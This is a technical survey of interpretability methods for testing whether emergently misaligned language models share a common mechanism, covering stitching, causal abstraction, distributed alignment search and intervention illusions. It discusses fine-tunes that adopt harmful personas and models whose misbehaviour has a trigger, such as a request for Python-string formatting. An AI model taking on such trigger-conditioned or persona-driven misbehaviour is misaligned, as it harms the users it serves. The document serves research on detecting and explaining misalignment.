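Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that this conclusion can be badly wrong. They took a classifier trained on plain patches of colour and another trained on greyscale handwritten digits. Using only images with no digit in them, they trained a stitch that assigned each colour to a digit. The combined network classified every image correctly, while the digit classifier alone scored 99.0% on its own task. The colour model clearly did not represent the shapes of digits.

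Smith and colleagues found that stitching could work even without a donor network. They generated ten clusters of random vectors and stitched them into the digit classifier with full success. They also stitched an image classifier into a network that recognizes birds by their songs, and the combination reached 88.4% accuracy on images, compared with 78.0% for the birdsong network on its own recordings. They argue that the donor's activations were already well clustered, so the stitch only had to send each cluster to the right output. When they made the random clusters noisier, accuracy fell.

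The same thing could easily happen with misaligned models. Almost any language model will represent requests that invite harm differently from other requests. A stitch trained to reproduce misaligned answers could learn to convert that difference into activations that trigger misbehaviour in the target, even if the donor were well behaved. One safeguard would be to train a second stitch from the donor's starting model. If that also produced misalignment, the first stitch's success would not be evidence of what the donor had learned.

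Other anomalies support this reading. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, stitched late layers of one small image network into much earlier layers of another with high accuracy. Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, compared layers within a single network, where each layer should be most similar to itself. Stitches trained for accuracy passed this minimal check for only 64% of layers in one type of image network and 24% in another. They argue that this happens because such training creates activations that are unlike any the target normally receives but happen to give the right answers.

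Balogh and Jelasity recommend fitting the map to the target's activations instead of its output, and maps fitted this way passed the check every time. Syed fitted maps between model families the same way, but the misalignment directions they transferred did no better than random ones, so the intervention itself still needs controls.

Another remedy is to require a good stitch in each direction, which *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) argues is necessary for two representations to be functionally similar. This excludes a donor that merely contains more information than the target. It would not have excluded the colour and digit models, because each contains enough information to separate ten clusters. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* argues that ordinary stitching fails because it does not account for which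 input changes each model ignores. A model that responds to colour ignores shape, but measuring accuracy on images where colour and shape go together will not reveal this.

### Model Alignment Search

Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, describes a more restrictive alternative. It combines stitching with distributed alignment search, a method for matching part of a network to a variable in an algorithm. Each model gets a single learned rotation $Q$ (with a scaling factor), which rearranges its activation so that the part that affects behaviour occupies the first few coordinates. The exchange swaps only those coordinates:

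$$\tilde h_B = Q_B^{-1}\big[(I - D)\,Q_B h_B + D\,Q_A h_A\big]$$

Here $D$ keeps the chosen coordinates and sets the others to zero. The researcher rotates both activations, replaces the chosen coordinates of B's with A's, rotates the result back and lets B continue running. The exchange succeeds if B then produces the output expected from A's activation.

Training includes exchanges from A to B, from B to A, and between two inputs within each model. The within-model exchanges push each rotation to separate what affects the model's behaviour from what doesn't. Because each model has only one rotation, the map from A to B is the exact reverse of the map from B to A. Three models therefore need three rotations, whereas ordinary stitching would need six maps. Grant reports the accuracy of the worst direction, so a failure in one direction is visible even when transfer in the other is easy.

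The method is a stricter test than stitching because it leaves the rest of B's activation in place. A stitch replaces the whole vector, so it only has to produce one workable vector for each output, and it can use parts of A's activation that have no effect in A. In small recurrent networks trained to count, a rank-2 stitch worked almost perfectly, while the rotations had to exchange about four dimensions.

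Grant also compared recurrent networks with transformers on the counting task. A network sees between 1 and 20 objects, then has to produce the same number of response tokens and stop. Both kinds of network were more than 99.99% accurate. Their hidden states appeared considerably similar on two standard measures that only correlate activations, but exchanging activations between the two kinds of network mostly failed.

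Earlier work explains this result by showing that the recurrent network keeps a running count in its hidden state, whereas the transformer recomputes the count from the earlier tokens at each step. Replacing the transformer's state at one position therefore has little lasting effect, because the transformer recounts at the next position. The two models behave identically but use different algorithms, a difference that exchanging activations detected and correlation did not.

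It also shows that whether an exchange fails depends on where the researcher makes it. If two misaligned models spread the relevant information over many prompt tokens, as the cache experiments suggest, swapping activations at one position could fail even when their mechanisms match. Grant has a variant for such cases that exchanges activations at every position up to a chosen point.

Grant used that variant to compare toxic and nontoxic language models. Grant fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on either toxic or nontoxic text, with three random seeds for each, and learned rotations for pairs of the resulting models. The score was the share of tokens that the target predicted correctly when continuing the donor's text. Exchanges between two toxic models scored higher than exchanges between a toxic model and a nontoxic one. Grant suggests that developers might diagnose a suspect model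 by comparing it with models known to be toxic or harmless.

The result is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it first appears. Exchanges between two nontoxic models did not score significantly better than exchanges between a nontoxic model and a toxic one, so a similar disposition does not reliably raise the score. Toxic models may simply write more predictable text, which would make any toxic donor easier to continue. The models also learned toxicity directly from toxic examples, so the experiment does not test how narrow training leads to broad misbehaviour.

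The score also combines everything that helps predict the next token, including grammar and topic. In the counting experiments, Grant could exchange a single variable because the tasks have known variables. The count in one network exchanged well with the number of operations remaining in a network trained on arithmetic, but less well with that network's running total, even over the same range of numbers. To exchange only what makes two language models misaligned, a researcher would first have to propose what the variables are.

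## Causal abstraction as a test for a common algorithm

A researcher proposes the variables by writing down a simple algorithm that might explain the behaviour. Causal abstraction is a theory of how to test whether a network follows such an algorithm. It can show that two misaligned models share an algorithm even if they implement it with different attention heads or activation directions.

For example, psychologists study reasoning about relations with a task whose input is four objects, $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. The right answer is "true" if $a = b$ and $c = d$, or if neither equality holds, and "false" otherwise. An obvious algorithm compares $a$ with $b$, compares $c$ with $d$, and then compares the two results. A network that always answers correctly might use this algorithm or a quite different one, and we can't tell which from its answers alone.

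### Causal models and alignment maps

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule for computing its value from the others. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, write it as

$$\mathcal{M} = \big(\mathbf{V}, \{F_X\}_{X \in \mathbf{V}}\big),$$

where $\mathbf{V}$ is the set of variables and $F_X$ is the rule for variable $X$. Input variables depend on nothing else in the model, output variables affect nothing else, and the rest are inner variables. In the example, the inner variables are $L$ (whether $a = b$) and $R$ (whether $c = d$), and the output is "true" if $L = R$. An intervention replaces a variable's rule with a fixed value. If all four objects are triangles but a researcher forces $L$ to be false, the output changes from "true" to "false".

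A neural network is also a causal model, with a variable for every activation. An alignment map assigns each of the algorithm's variables $X$ a group of activations and a function $\pi_X$ that translates their values into a value of $X$. The map ignores activations outside these groups. It also discards detail within them, because many activation vectors can translate into the same value, such as "$L$ is true".

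The algorithm $H$ is a constructive abstraction of the network $N$ if intervening on the network and translating the result always gives the same answer as translating the intervention and running the algorithm:

$$\tau\big(N_i(x)\big) = H_{\omega(i)}\big(\tau(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is an input, $i$ is an intervention on the network, $\tau$ applies all the translations $\pi_X$ at once, and $\omega$ turns $i$ into the matching intervention on the algorithm. The equation must hold for every input and every intervention that the map can translate.

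### Interchange intervention accuracy

The theory doesn't determine which interventions to test. Researchers mostly use interchange interventions, in which they run the network on a base input, replace one group of activations with the values those activations take on a source input, and let the run finish. They prefer this method because the network itself computes the replacement values and the algorithm specifies what those values mean.

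Suppose the base is (triangle, triangle, triangle, square) and the source is (square, triangle, triangle, triangle). In the base, $L$ is true and $R$ is false, so the answer is "false". In the source, $L$ is false. Importing that value into the base makes $L$ and $R$ both false, so the algorithm's output becomes "true". If the chosen activations play the same role as $L$, copying them from the source into the base should also change the network's answer to "true".

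Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such tests that the network passes. For a variable $X$ and a set $D$ of pairs of base $b$ and source $s$,

$$\mathrm{IIA}_X = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbb{1}\big[N_{X \leftarrow s}(b) = H_{X \leftarrow s}(b)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. An exact abstraction has an IIA of 1. Networks trained on realistic tasks rarely reach it, so researchers treat the score as a matter of degree.

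### Distributed alignment search

A network need not store a variable in neurons of its own. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that computes "$x_1$ and $x_2$" for inputs of 0 or 1. Its two hidden neurons are

$$h_1 = x_1\cos 20^\circ - x_2 \sin 20^\circ, \qquad h_2 = x_1 \sin 20^\circ + x_2\cos 20^\circ,$$

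and it answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2 > 1.8$. This gives the right answer on all four inputs. Now take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and try to import $x_1$ by copying $h_1$. The sum becomes $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$, so the network answers "false", although the algorithm's answer with $x_1 = 1$ is "true". Each neuron contains a mixture of the two inputs. If the researcher first rotates the pair $(h_1, h_2)$ back by 20°, the new coordinates are exactly $x_1$ and $x_2$. Exchanging the first of these and rotating back gives a sum of 1.88 and the correct answer.

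Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation. The researcher freezes the network and picks a layer and a number of dimensions $k$ for the variable. For each pair of base and source inputs, the procedure replaces the first $k$ rotated coordinates of the base run with those of the source run, as Model Alignment Search does, but only between runs of one network. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to bring the network's answers closer to the algorithm's. The learned $k$-dimensional subspace stands for the variable.

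Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested three algorithms against networks trained on the task with two pairs. With 16 neurons per layer and 8 exchanged dimensions, the best IIA in the first layer was 1.00 for the algorithm that computes both $L$ and $R$, 0.90 for one that computes only $L$ before the final step, and 0.52, about chance, for one that only stores the identity of the first object. All three algorithms solve the task perfectly, so behavioural tests could not have ranked them. The scores come from the same examples used to fit the rotations, and a stricter test would use new ones.

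### The criterion for two models

For two models A and B, the criterion is that a single algorithm $H$ abstracts both. Let $D$ be a fixed set of base and source inputs, let $\Phi$ be a restricted class of alignment maps, and let $\varepsilon$ be a tolerance chosen in advance. There must be maps $\varphi_A$ and $\varphi_B$ in $\Phi$ such that, for every inner variable $X$ of $H$ and for the output,

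$$\mathrm{IIA}_X(H, A, \varphi_A) \ge 1-\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{IIA}_X(H, B, \varphi_B) \ge 1-\varepsilon.$$

The two maps can differ, so the criterion doesn't require the models to share a direction or heads. But both maps must be of the same restricted kind, such as rotations that exchange at most $k$ dimensions at one layer. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) showed that an unrestricted map can make almost any algorithm fit almost any network.

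Researchers must also test both models on the same inputs. Otherwise the algorithm might describe model A on medical questions and model B on financial ones. Even on the same inputs, two models could each score 0.8 while failing on different input pairs, so researchers should compare the failures as well as the average scores.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) suggests also testing for generalization. We would expect a child who had learned the algorithm for comparing pairs to succeed on a new version of the task with different shapes. Researchers can apply the same standard by fitting the alignment maps on some kinds of prompt and scoring them on others.

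### Why matching the output is trivial

An algorithm with no inner variables is just a table of inputs and outputs. Any two models that misbehave on the same prompts fit the table "these prompts get misaligned answers", whatever happens inside them. IIA doesn't help in this case. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that if the base and source are always the same input, IIA is the ordinary accuracy of the algorithm's predictions.

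Adding an inner variable that stores the final answer does not help. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10, then used DAS to test seven algorithms at each of the model's 12 layers. Three algorithms kept one number separate, three added two of the numbers first, and one added all three at once and passed the sum to the output.

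The all-at-once algorithm had a perfect IIA at every layer, even the first four. The algorithms with separate numbers also scored highly in those four layers, which suggests that the model had not yet added anything there. A subspace of 256 dimensions was big enough to carry everything that determined the answer, so exchanging it would produce the source's answer whether or not it contained the sum. The algorithms that added two numbers first could fail, and they were only partly accurate between layers 4 and 11, so their scores were informative about how the model adds.

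Some subspace near the last layer of a misaligned model will carry the information that determines whether the answer is harmful. Finding such a subspace in two models shows only that both give harmful answers.

### The toy models again

The toy models A and B both misbehave when an internal variable $w$ is 1, but A copies $w$ from the speaker feature $p$ and B copies it from the topic feature $t$. On test prompts where $p$ always equals $t$, steering and ablation gave the same results in both models.

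Take "misaligned if and only if $p = 1$" as the algorithm, with $p$ as its inner variable. The researcher exchanges $p$ alone, before the model computes $w$, and counts an answer as misaligned if its logit is positive. There are four combinations of base and source:

| $p$ in base | $p$ in source | Algorithm's prediction | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | aligned | aligned | aligned |
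| 0 | 1 | misaligned | misaligned | aligned |
| 1 | 0 | aligned | aligned | misaligned |
| 1 | 1 | misaligned | misaligned | misaligned |

Model A matches the prediction all four times, so its IIA is 1. Model B does not use $p$ and keeps the answer determined by its own topic, so it matches only twice and its IIA is 0.5, which is chance level. The algorithm therefore abstracts A but not B, and the exchange distinguishes two models that matched steering could not. If the algorithm were instead "misaligned if and only if $t = 1$", the scores would be reversed.

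Both of B's successes come from rows where the base and source have the same value, so the exchange changes nothing. Real models can have a much higher baseline than 0.5. Suppose a fine-tune gives misaligned answers on 27% of prompts. If a researcher pairs prompts at random, exchanging a component that has no effect will still give the predicted answer whenever both prompts get the same kind of answer, which happens $0.27^2 + 0.73^2 \approx 61\%$ of the time. It is better to score only the pairs for which the algorithm predicts a change.

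The toy result also depends on our knowing which coordinate is $p$. If DAS had to find it from these test prompts alone, it could select B's topic coordinate as $p$ and reach an IIA of 1, because the two features always agree in these prompts. Adding prompts in which villains discuss harmless topics and harmless speakers discuss dangerous ones solves this problem. B's answers to those prompts differ from the algorithm's outputs even without an intervention, so no choice of subspace could give B a perfect score.

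A coarser algorithm, "misaligned if and only if $w = 1$", abstracts both models, so whether they count as sharing an algorithm depends on which inner variables the researcher includes.

### Two candidate algorithms for emergent misalignment

Nobody knows the algorithm for emergent misalignment, but the two leading explanations each suggest a candidate. In the first, fine-tuning shifts the model's assistant character towards a harmful persona, and a single variable $P$ for that persona affects answers to every kind of task. In the second, the model has a separate variable $S_k$ for each kind of task $k$, and $S_k$ is high when the prompt resembles the harmful training data.

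$$\begin{aligned}
\textbf{Persona:}\quad & \text{prompt} \to P \to \text{misaligned answers on all tasks}\\[4pt]
\textbf{Similarity:}\quad & \text{prompt} \to S_1 \to \text{misaligned answers on task 1}\\
& \text{prompt} \to S_2 \to \text{misaligned answers on task 2}
\end{aligned}$$

The persona graph fits the finding that single autoencoder features can increase or reduce misalignment. Vetter and colleagues traced such features to web documents about villainous characters and domination. Fine-tuning on those human-written documents did not cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same content did. Fine-tuning on documents about villains is evidently not enough to activate the persona, if there is one.

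Other results fit a single persona less well. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on six kinds of harmful data. Some of the resulting models behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, while others behaved harmfully but identified as aligned AI systems. A variable $P$ that controlled both conduct and self-description would not produce the second group. Self-description could be dropped from the graph, but $P$ would then be less like a persona. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises the possibility that harmful fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters apart, in which case $P$ might have no clear values to exchange.

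The similarity graph draws on Li and colleagues, who found that fine-tuned models gave more evil answers to prompts closer to their training data. Before fine-tuning, the same models showed almost no such relationship (an average rank correlation of −0.07), so the nearby prompts were not simply more provocative. However, prompts close to the medical, financial and sports data also tended to be more open-ended, so a variable that seems to track similarity in models trained on those data might instead track how open-ended the prompt is.

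How one divides the tasks matters. According to *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), the spread of misalignment depends more on what the prompt asks the model to do than on the prompt's subject. On tutoring prompts about any subject, models trained on harmful tutoring misbehaved much more than models trained on harmful critiques. Medical and financial advice differ in subject but are the same task, so they may share a single $S_k$, and an exchange between them would probably succeed under either graph.

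### An exchange that would distinguish them

The decisive exchange therefore has to cross from one task to another. A researcher would use DAS to find a subspace that controls misalignment on advice prompts, and then exchange that subspace between advice and critique prompts:

| Source | Base | Persona graph | Similarity graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned advice | Aligned advice | becomes misaligned | becomes misaligned |
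| Misaligned advice | Aligned critique | becomes misaligned | stays aligned |
| Aligned advice | Misaligned critique | becomes aligned | stays misaligned |

The exchange within advice checks that the subspace works at all, and the other two exchanges distinguish the persona graph from the similarity graph. To test for a common algorithm, the researcher would repeat the whole procedure in a second fine-tuned model, such as one trained on insecure code. If the persona graph fitted one model and the similarity graph fitted the other, the two models would not share an algorithm at this level of detail.

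This design needs runs in which the variable is on and runs in which it is off. If fine-tuning switches the persona on for every prompt, exchanges between the model's own runs can never import a different value. The aligned runs could instead come from the starting model, or the test could use models whose misbehaviour has a trigger. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that were trained on a mixture containing only 5% insecure code and misbehaved when asked to format their answers as Python strings. The same question with and without that request would make a well-matched base and source. The trigger doesn't favour either graph, since a Python string resembles the training data but could also bring out a persona.

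The choice of layer can also mislead the researcher. Separate similarity variables might all feed into one later variable, as $p$ or $t$ feeds into $w$ in the toy models. An exchange after that point would carry over from advice to critique under both graphs. The researcher should therefore repeat the exchange at earlier layers, where the two graphs' predictions still differ.

Finally, a subspace that behaves like one variable may contain several. Geiger, Wu and colleagues found a 256-dimensional subspace in BERT, an early language model, that seemed to represent whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", with an IIA of 1.00. But a second rotation split the subspace into parts that stored the identities of the two words, with an IIA of 0.98. The network had stored both words together without computing the relation between them. A large "persona" subspace could similarly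 contain $S_1$, $S_2$ and so on as separate parts, so the researcher should try to split it by task.

No published study appears to have measured IIA for either graph, or for any other named algorithm, in emergently misaligned models. Grant came closest by exchanging learned subspaces between toxic and nontoxic fine-tunes, but did not specify a variable for toxicity. Haseeb and Tahir exchanged attention heads between emergently misaligned models, but they also had no algorithm to predict what each exchange should do. Their results are evidence for shared components, but the claim of a shared algorithm remains untested.

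### Interpretive equivalence

It may be possible to test whether two models share an algorithm without knowing what the algorithm is. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, call two models interpretively equivalent if the same high-level algorithm describes both. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other, so one can compare sets of networks without writing the algorithm down.

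Their procedure, Congruity, first creates variants of each model by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. The variants should still follow the original algorithm. The procedure then compares hidden activations, measuring how well a linear map can predict one network's activations from another's and vice versa. In each of $n$ rounds it makes two comparisons:

1. Is model 1 at least as similar to its own variant as to model 2?
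2. Is model 2 at least as similar to its own variant as to model 1?

Each "yes" adds 1 to a total $s$, and the score is

$$\text{congruity} = 1 - \left|\frac{s}{n} - 1\right|.$$

If the models use different algorithms, each should always be closer to its own variant, so $s/n = 2$ and the score is 0. If they use the same algorithm, each should be closer to its own variant only about half the time, so $s/n$ is about 1 and the score is close to 1.

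The formula has a weakness, since $s/n$ is also 1 if one answer is always "yes" and the other always "no". That could happen if model 1's variants were all very similar and model 2's were widely scattered, even if the algorithms differed. Reporting the two comparisons separately would reveal the problem.

Suppose $p$ and $t$ vary independently across prompts in the toy models. The unmodified activations are $(p, t, p)$ in A and $(p, t, t)$ in B, and a linear map converts either into the other exactly. The variants scramble the feature that each model ignores, which leaves only $p$ intact in A and only $t$ intact in B. Two variants of A therefore share $p$, but a variant of A and a variant of B share nothing. This lets Congruity tell the models apart, which it could not do on the original test prompts, where $p = t$.

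### Six known algorithms and two model families

Sun and Toneva first tried Congruity on models whose algorithms they knew. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that begin by sorting the list and two that look for duplicates by comparing or counting elements. They built each algorithm into a transformer and trained 100 variants of it, giving 600 models with 2 to 6 layers. All were at least 96% accurate.

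Congruity was high between models with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting groups. The score therefore reflects partial similarity as well as identity, which is useful but makes an intermediate value hard to interpret. In another experiment, GPT-2's general next-word prediction had a congruity of 0.48 with its part-of-speech identification, even though these are different tasks.

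Sun and Toneva then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models, with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters, on the kind of name-completion task that Zhang and colleagues gave to English and Chinese models. Earlier research had found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and a different one that was consistent across the Pythia models. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by replacing the outputs of attention heads outside these circuits with the same heads' outputs on a sentence with the names swapped. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

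This agrees with the earlier research, but the families also differ in their training data, which could make their activations less alike whatever algorithms they use. The 600 models are better evidence because Sun and Toneva controlled the algorithms directly. Fine-tunes of one starting model, by contrast, have so much in common that their activations might match even if their misbehaviour had different causes.

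Sun and Toneva prove a bound that makes the reliance on similar activations explicit. In simplified form,

$$d_{\text{algorithm}} \le \kappa_1 + \kappa_2 + d_{\text{activations}} + \text{error terms},$$

where $d_{\text{algorithm}}$ is the distance between the two algorithms' sets of implementations, $d_{\text{activations}}$ is the dissimilarity of the models' activations, and each $\kappa$ is the largest distance between two implementations of the same algorithm. Similar activations guarantee similar algorithms only if the $\kappa$ terms are small. A vague algorithm such as "adopt a harmful persona" has very diverse implementations, so for emergent misalignment they would probably be large.

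Congruity also requires some knowledge of the circuit. Sun and Toneva point out that it's enough to list components that don't matter for the task, which is much easier than finding a minimal circuit. No such list exists yet for emergent misalignment. Haseeb and Tahir ranked attention heads below one layer and left out the MLPs, and a head that has no effect on nine prompts may matter on others. If a researcher scrambled a component that contributed to the misbehaviour, the variant would no longer follow the original algorithm and the comparison would be meaningless.

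## How an intervention can succeed without revealing the mechanism

Researchers count an intervention as a success when the output changes as their hypothesis predicts, but that can happen even if the hypothesis is wrong. A rival explanation may predict the same change, a flexible alignment map may be able to produce any change, or the intervention may switch on a pathway that the model never uses on its own. Any of these can make two models appear to share a mechanism when they don't.

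### Many explanations for one network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counts how many explanations of a single network pass the usual tests. Its main example is a tiny network that computes XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another checks whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is, and returns true if either check passes. The two algorithms always give the same answer but use different intermediate variables.

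The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for the researchers to test every circuit, meaning every set of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' inner variables. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), including at least one for each algorithm.

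As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the search that began with algorithms.

These counts somewhat overstate the disagreement, because Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in different neurons as two incompatible explanations. XOR also has only four possible inputs, so there are few ways to rule out a wrong explanation. When they trained networks on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. A language model performs far more tasks, which may leave less room for rival explanations. But a network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Experiments on misaligned models, such as Haseeb and Tahir's, also often use few inputs.

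When comparing two models, it matters whether an explanation is unique. Someone who studies only one model can reasonably accept any explanation that predicts what the model does and helps people control it. But suppose two algorithms each fit both the medical and the financial fine-tune. A team that tests the first algorithm on the medical model and the second on the financial model will see both tests pass and report different mechanisms. Another team that tests the first algorithm on both models will also see both tests pass, but will report a shared mechanism.

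Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't resolve this, since simplicity did not single out one explanation in the experiments of Méloux and colleagues. It would help more to choose a list of rival algorithms in advance, test all of them on both models, and report which ones fail. An algorithm that fits one model but not the other is evidence of a difference. If every algorithm on the list passes on both models, the tests were not strict enough to tell the algorithms apart.

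### Maps that can fit any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves that if an alignment map can be any invertible function, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that does the task. The proof covers interchange interventions and needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- No layer loses information, so two different inputs never produce the same activations.
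- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that would lead to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the right answers.

The paper argues that these are reasonable for language models, although the third can fail in principle.

In outline, the proof works because the map itself can compute the algorithm. The activations at each layer still identify the input, so a complex enough map can recover the input, compute the value of the algorithm's variable, put that value in one coordinate and put the remaining information in the spare coordinates. The researcher then replaces the value in that one coordinate with the value from another input and applies the inverse map. If no real input produces this new combination of coordinates, the inverse map can send it to an activation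 that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists. There are only countably many combinations, so each can have its own activation, which keeps the map invertible.

Such maps can also be learned in practice. The paper trained flexible non-linear maps on Pythia models, using the name-completion task. The algorithm's one inner variable recorded whether the names came in the same order in both halves of the sentence. IIA reached 100% in randomly initialised models, which can't do the task. With linear maps, the score came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

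Researchers can detect this failure by checking the network's ordinary accuracy. If they exchange nothing, an invertible map followed by its reverse leaves the activation unchanged, so the random model's wrong answers remain visible. But the check doesn't help with two misaligned models that both give the predicted answers. With unrestricted maps, both would fit the persona graph, the similarity graph and every other algorithm that predicts those answers. Any two such models would then count as sharing all of these mechanisms, so claiming that they share one would be uninformative.

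Distributed alignment search (DAS) avoids this by allowing only rotations, which can do little computation. The restriction assumes that a model stores each variable in a linear subspace of its activations. That is often a good approximation, but the paper cites evidence of exceptions, including recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly. If one fine-tune stored a persona variable linearly and another stored it non-linearly, rotations would find it only in the first, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the two models use different algorithms.

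The paper's experiment on comparing pairs of objects shows how hard it is to choose the kind of map. With rotations, IIA for the correct algorithm dropped sharply by the third layer, but with non-linear maps it stayed nearly perfect at every layer. The variables may still have been there in a form that rotations can't isolate, or the non-linear maps may have computed them. The scores fit both explanations. The paper offers no general rule for deciding how much flexibility to allow, but a researcher who compares two models should at least choose the kind of map before seeing the scores.

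### The dormant-pathway illusion

Even a single linear direction can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that has one input $x$, three hidden neurons and one output $y$:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The output always equals the input, and the third neuron carries the value. The first neuron varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could change the output but is always zero.

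Suppose a researcher runs the network on $x = 1$ and patches in activations from a run on $x = 5$, but only along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. The patch changes the output even though this direction leaves out the third neuron. The first neuron is 1 in one run and 5 in the other, and the patch divides that difference between the first two neurons. The activation changes from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. By the usual standard, the researcher has found where the network stores its input, but the effect came through the second neuron, which is never active in normal use.

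Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. They used DAS to find a direction in one MLP layer that appeared to encode the order of the names. Patching it cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%. Patching the layer's entire activation didn't reduce the preference at all, and in fact raised it by 8%. They then removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights ignore. A direction that the model really used would have kept most of its effect, but this one's fell to 13.5%. For comparison, a direction learned in the residual stream had an effect of 140.7%, and 127.5% after the same treatment. (Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.)

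*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under this definition. It attributes the practical examples to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The three-neuron network gives the first objection some support, because the labels "illusory", "disconnected" and "dormant" depend on the choice of coordinates. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the hidden layer's coordinates makes the "illusory" direction the one that carries the signal, and the other two the disconnected and dormant pair. They answer that in a real model, such a rotation would have to mix separate components, such as an MLP layer and the residual stream. This seems right, and the failure of the whole-layer patch in GPT-2 is hard to explain if the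 layer normally carries the signal.

According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also argue that an explanation found with DAS is still useful for predicting and manipulating the model. That could be enough for a developer who only wants to control a model. But it isn't enough to show that two models misbehave for the same reason, because that claim is about what happens when nobody intervenes.

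Dormant pathways are a particular problem when both models were fine-tuned from the same starting model. Their weights are so similar that a dormant pathway in one is probably present in the other, and the same direction could activate it in both. The interventions would then have closely matching effects, even if the models' own misbehaviour had different causes.

### Activations that never occur naturally

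Patching a dormant direction is one of several interventions that can produce activations unlike those the model normally has. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that adding average differences, reconstructing activations with sparse autoencoders and exchanging subspaces with DAS all do this. The paper calls the divergence harmless if later layers ignore it, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway.

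A small circuit in the paper shows how one vector can change an answer either through a mechanism the circuit already uses or through one it doesn't. The circuit classifies an input as A if the total of its three units is above zero, and otherwise as B. There are two inputs of each class. The researchers added the average difference between the A and B activations to each B input, and both changed to class A, as intended. For one of them, the first unit produced the new answer, as it does for one of the real A inputs. For the other, the answer came entirely from the third unit, which is silent on all four original inputs.

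The misalignment direction is also an average difference, so adding it to a well-behaved model might cause misbehaviour through the normal mechanism on some prompts and through an unnatural one on others. The overall misalignment rate would not reveal this.

Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the claim. The route doesn't matter if a researcher claims only that a direction can make two models misbehave, but misbehavior produced by an unnatural route is not evidence that both models normally misbehave through that direction. A divergence can also have no visible effect on one set of prompts and change the answer on others. In an extended version of the circuit, the patched activation gave class A in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others, including contexts where no natural input would have produced C. Grant and colleagues therefore recommend testing an intervention in several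 contexts, but they have no general method for distinguishing harmful from harmless divergence.

### Planting false pathways

Such a method is hard to develop partly because nobody knows which interventions on a real model succeed for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, got around this by adding hidden pathways to four language models, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. The pathways stay inactive on every test prompt, so the models answer as before. If an intervention succeeds but its result reverses when the researchers switch the pathways off, it must have worked through them. The two tasks were choosing a verb that agrees with its subject and choosing a pronoun that fits a person's gender.

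Measuring how far the patched activation lies from natural ones failed to identify such false successes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, two common distance measures scored 0.21 to 0.46 on the pronoun task and never more than 0.62 on either task. Scores below 0.5 mean that the false successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change can alter the decision through a hidden pathway, while a genuine change of mechanism often requires a larger one.

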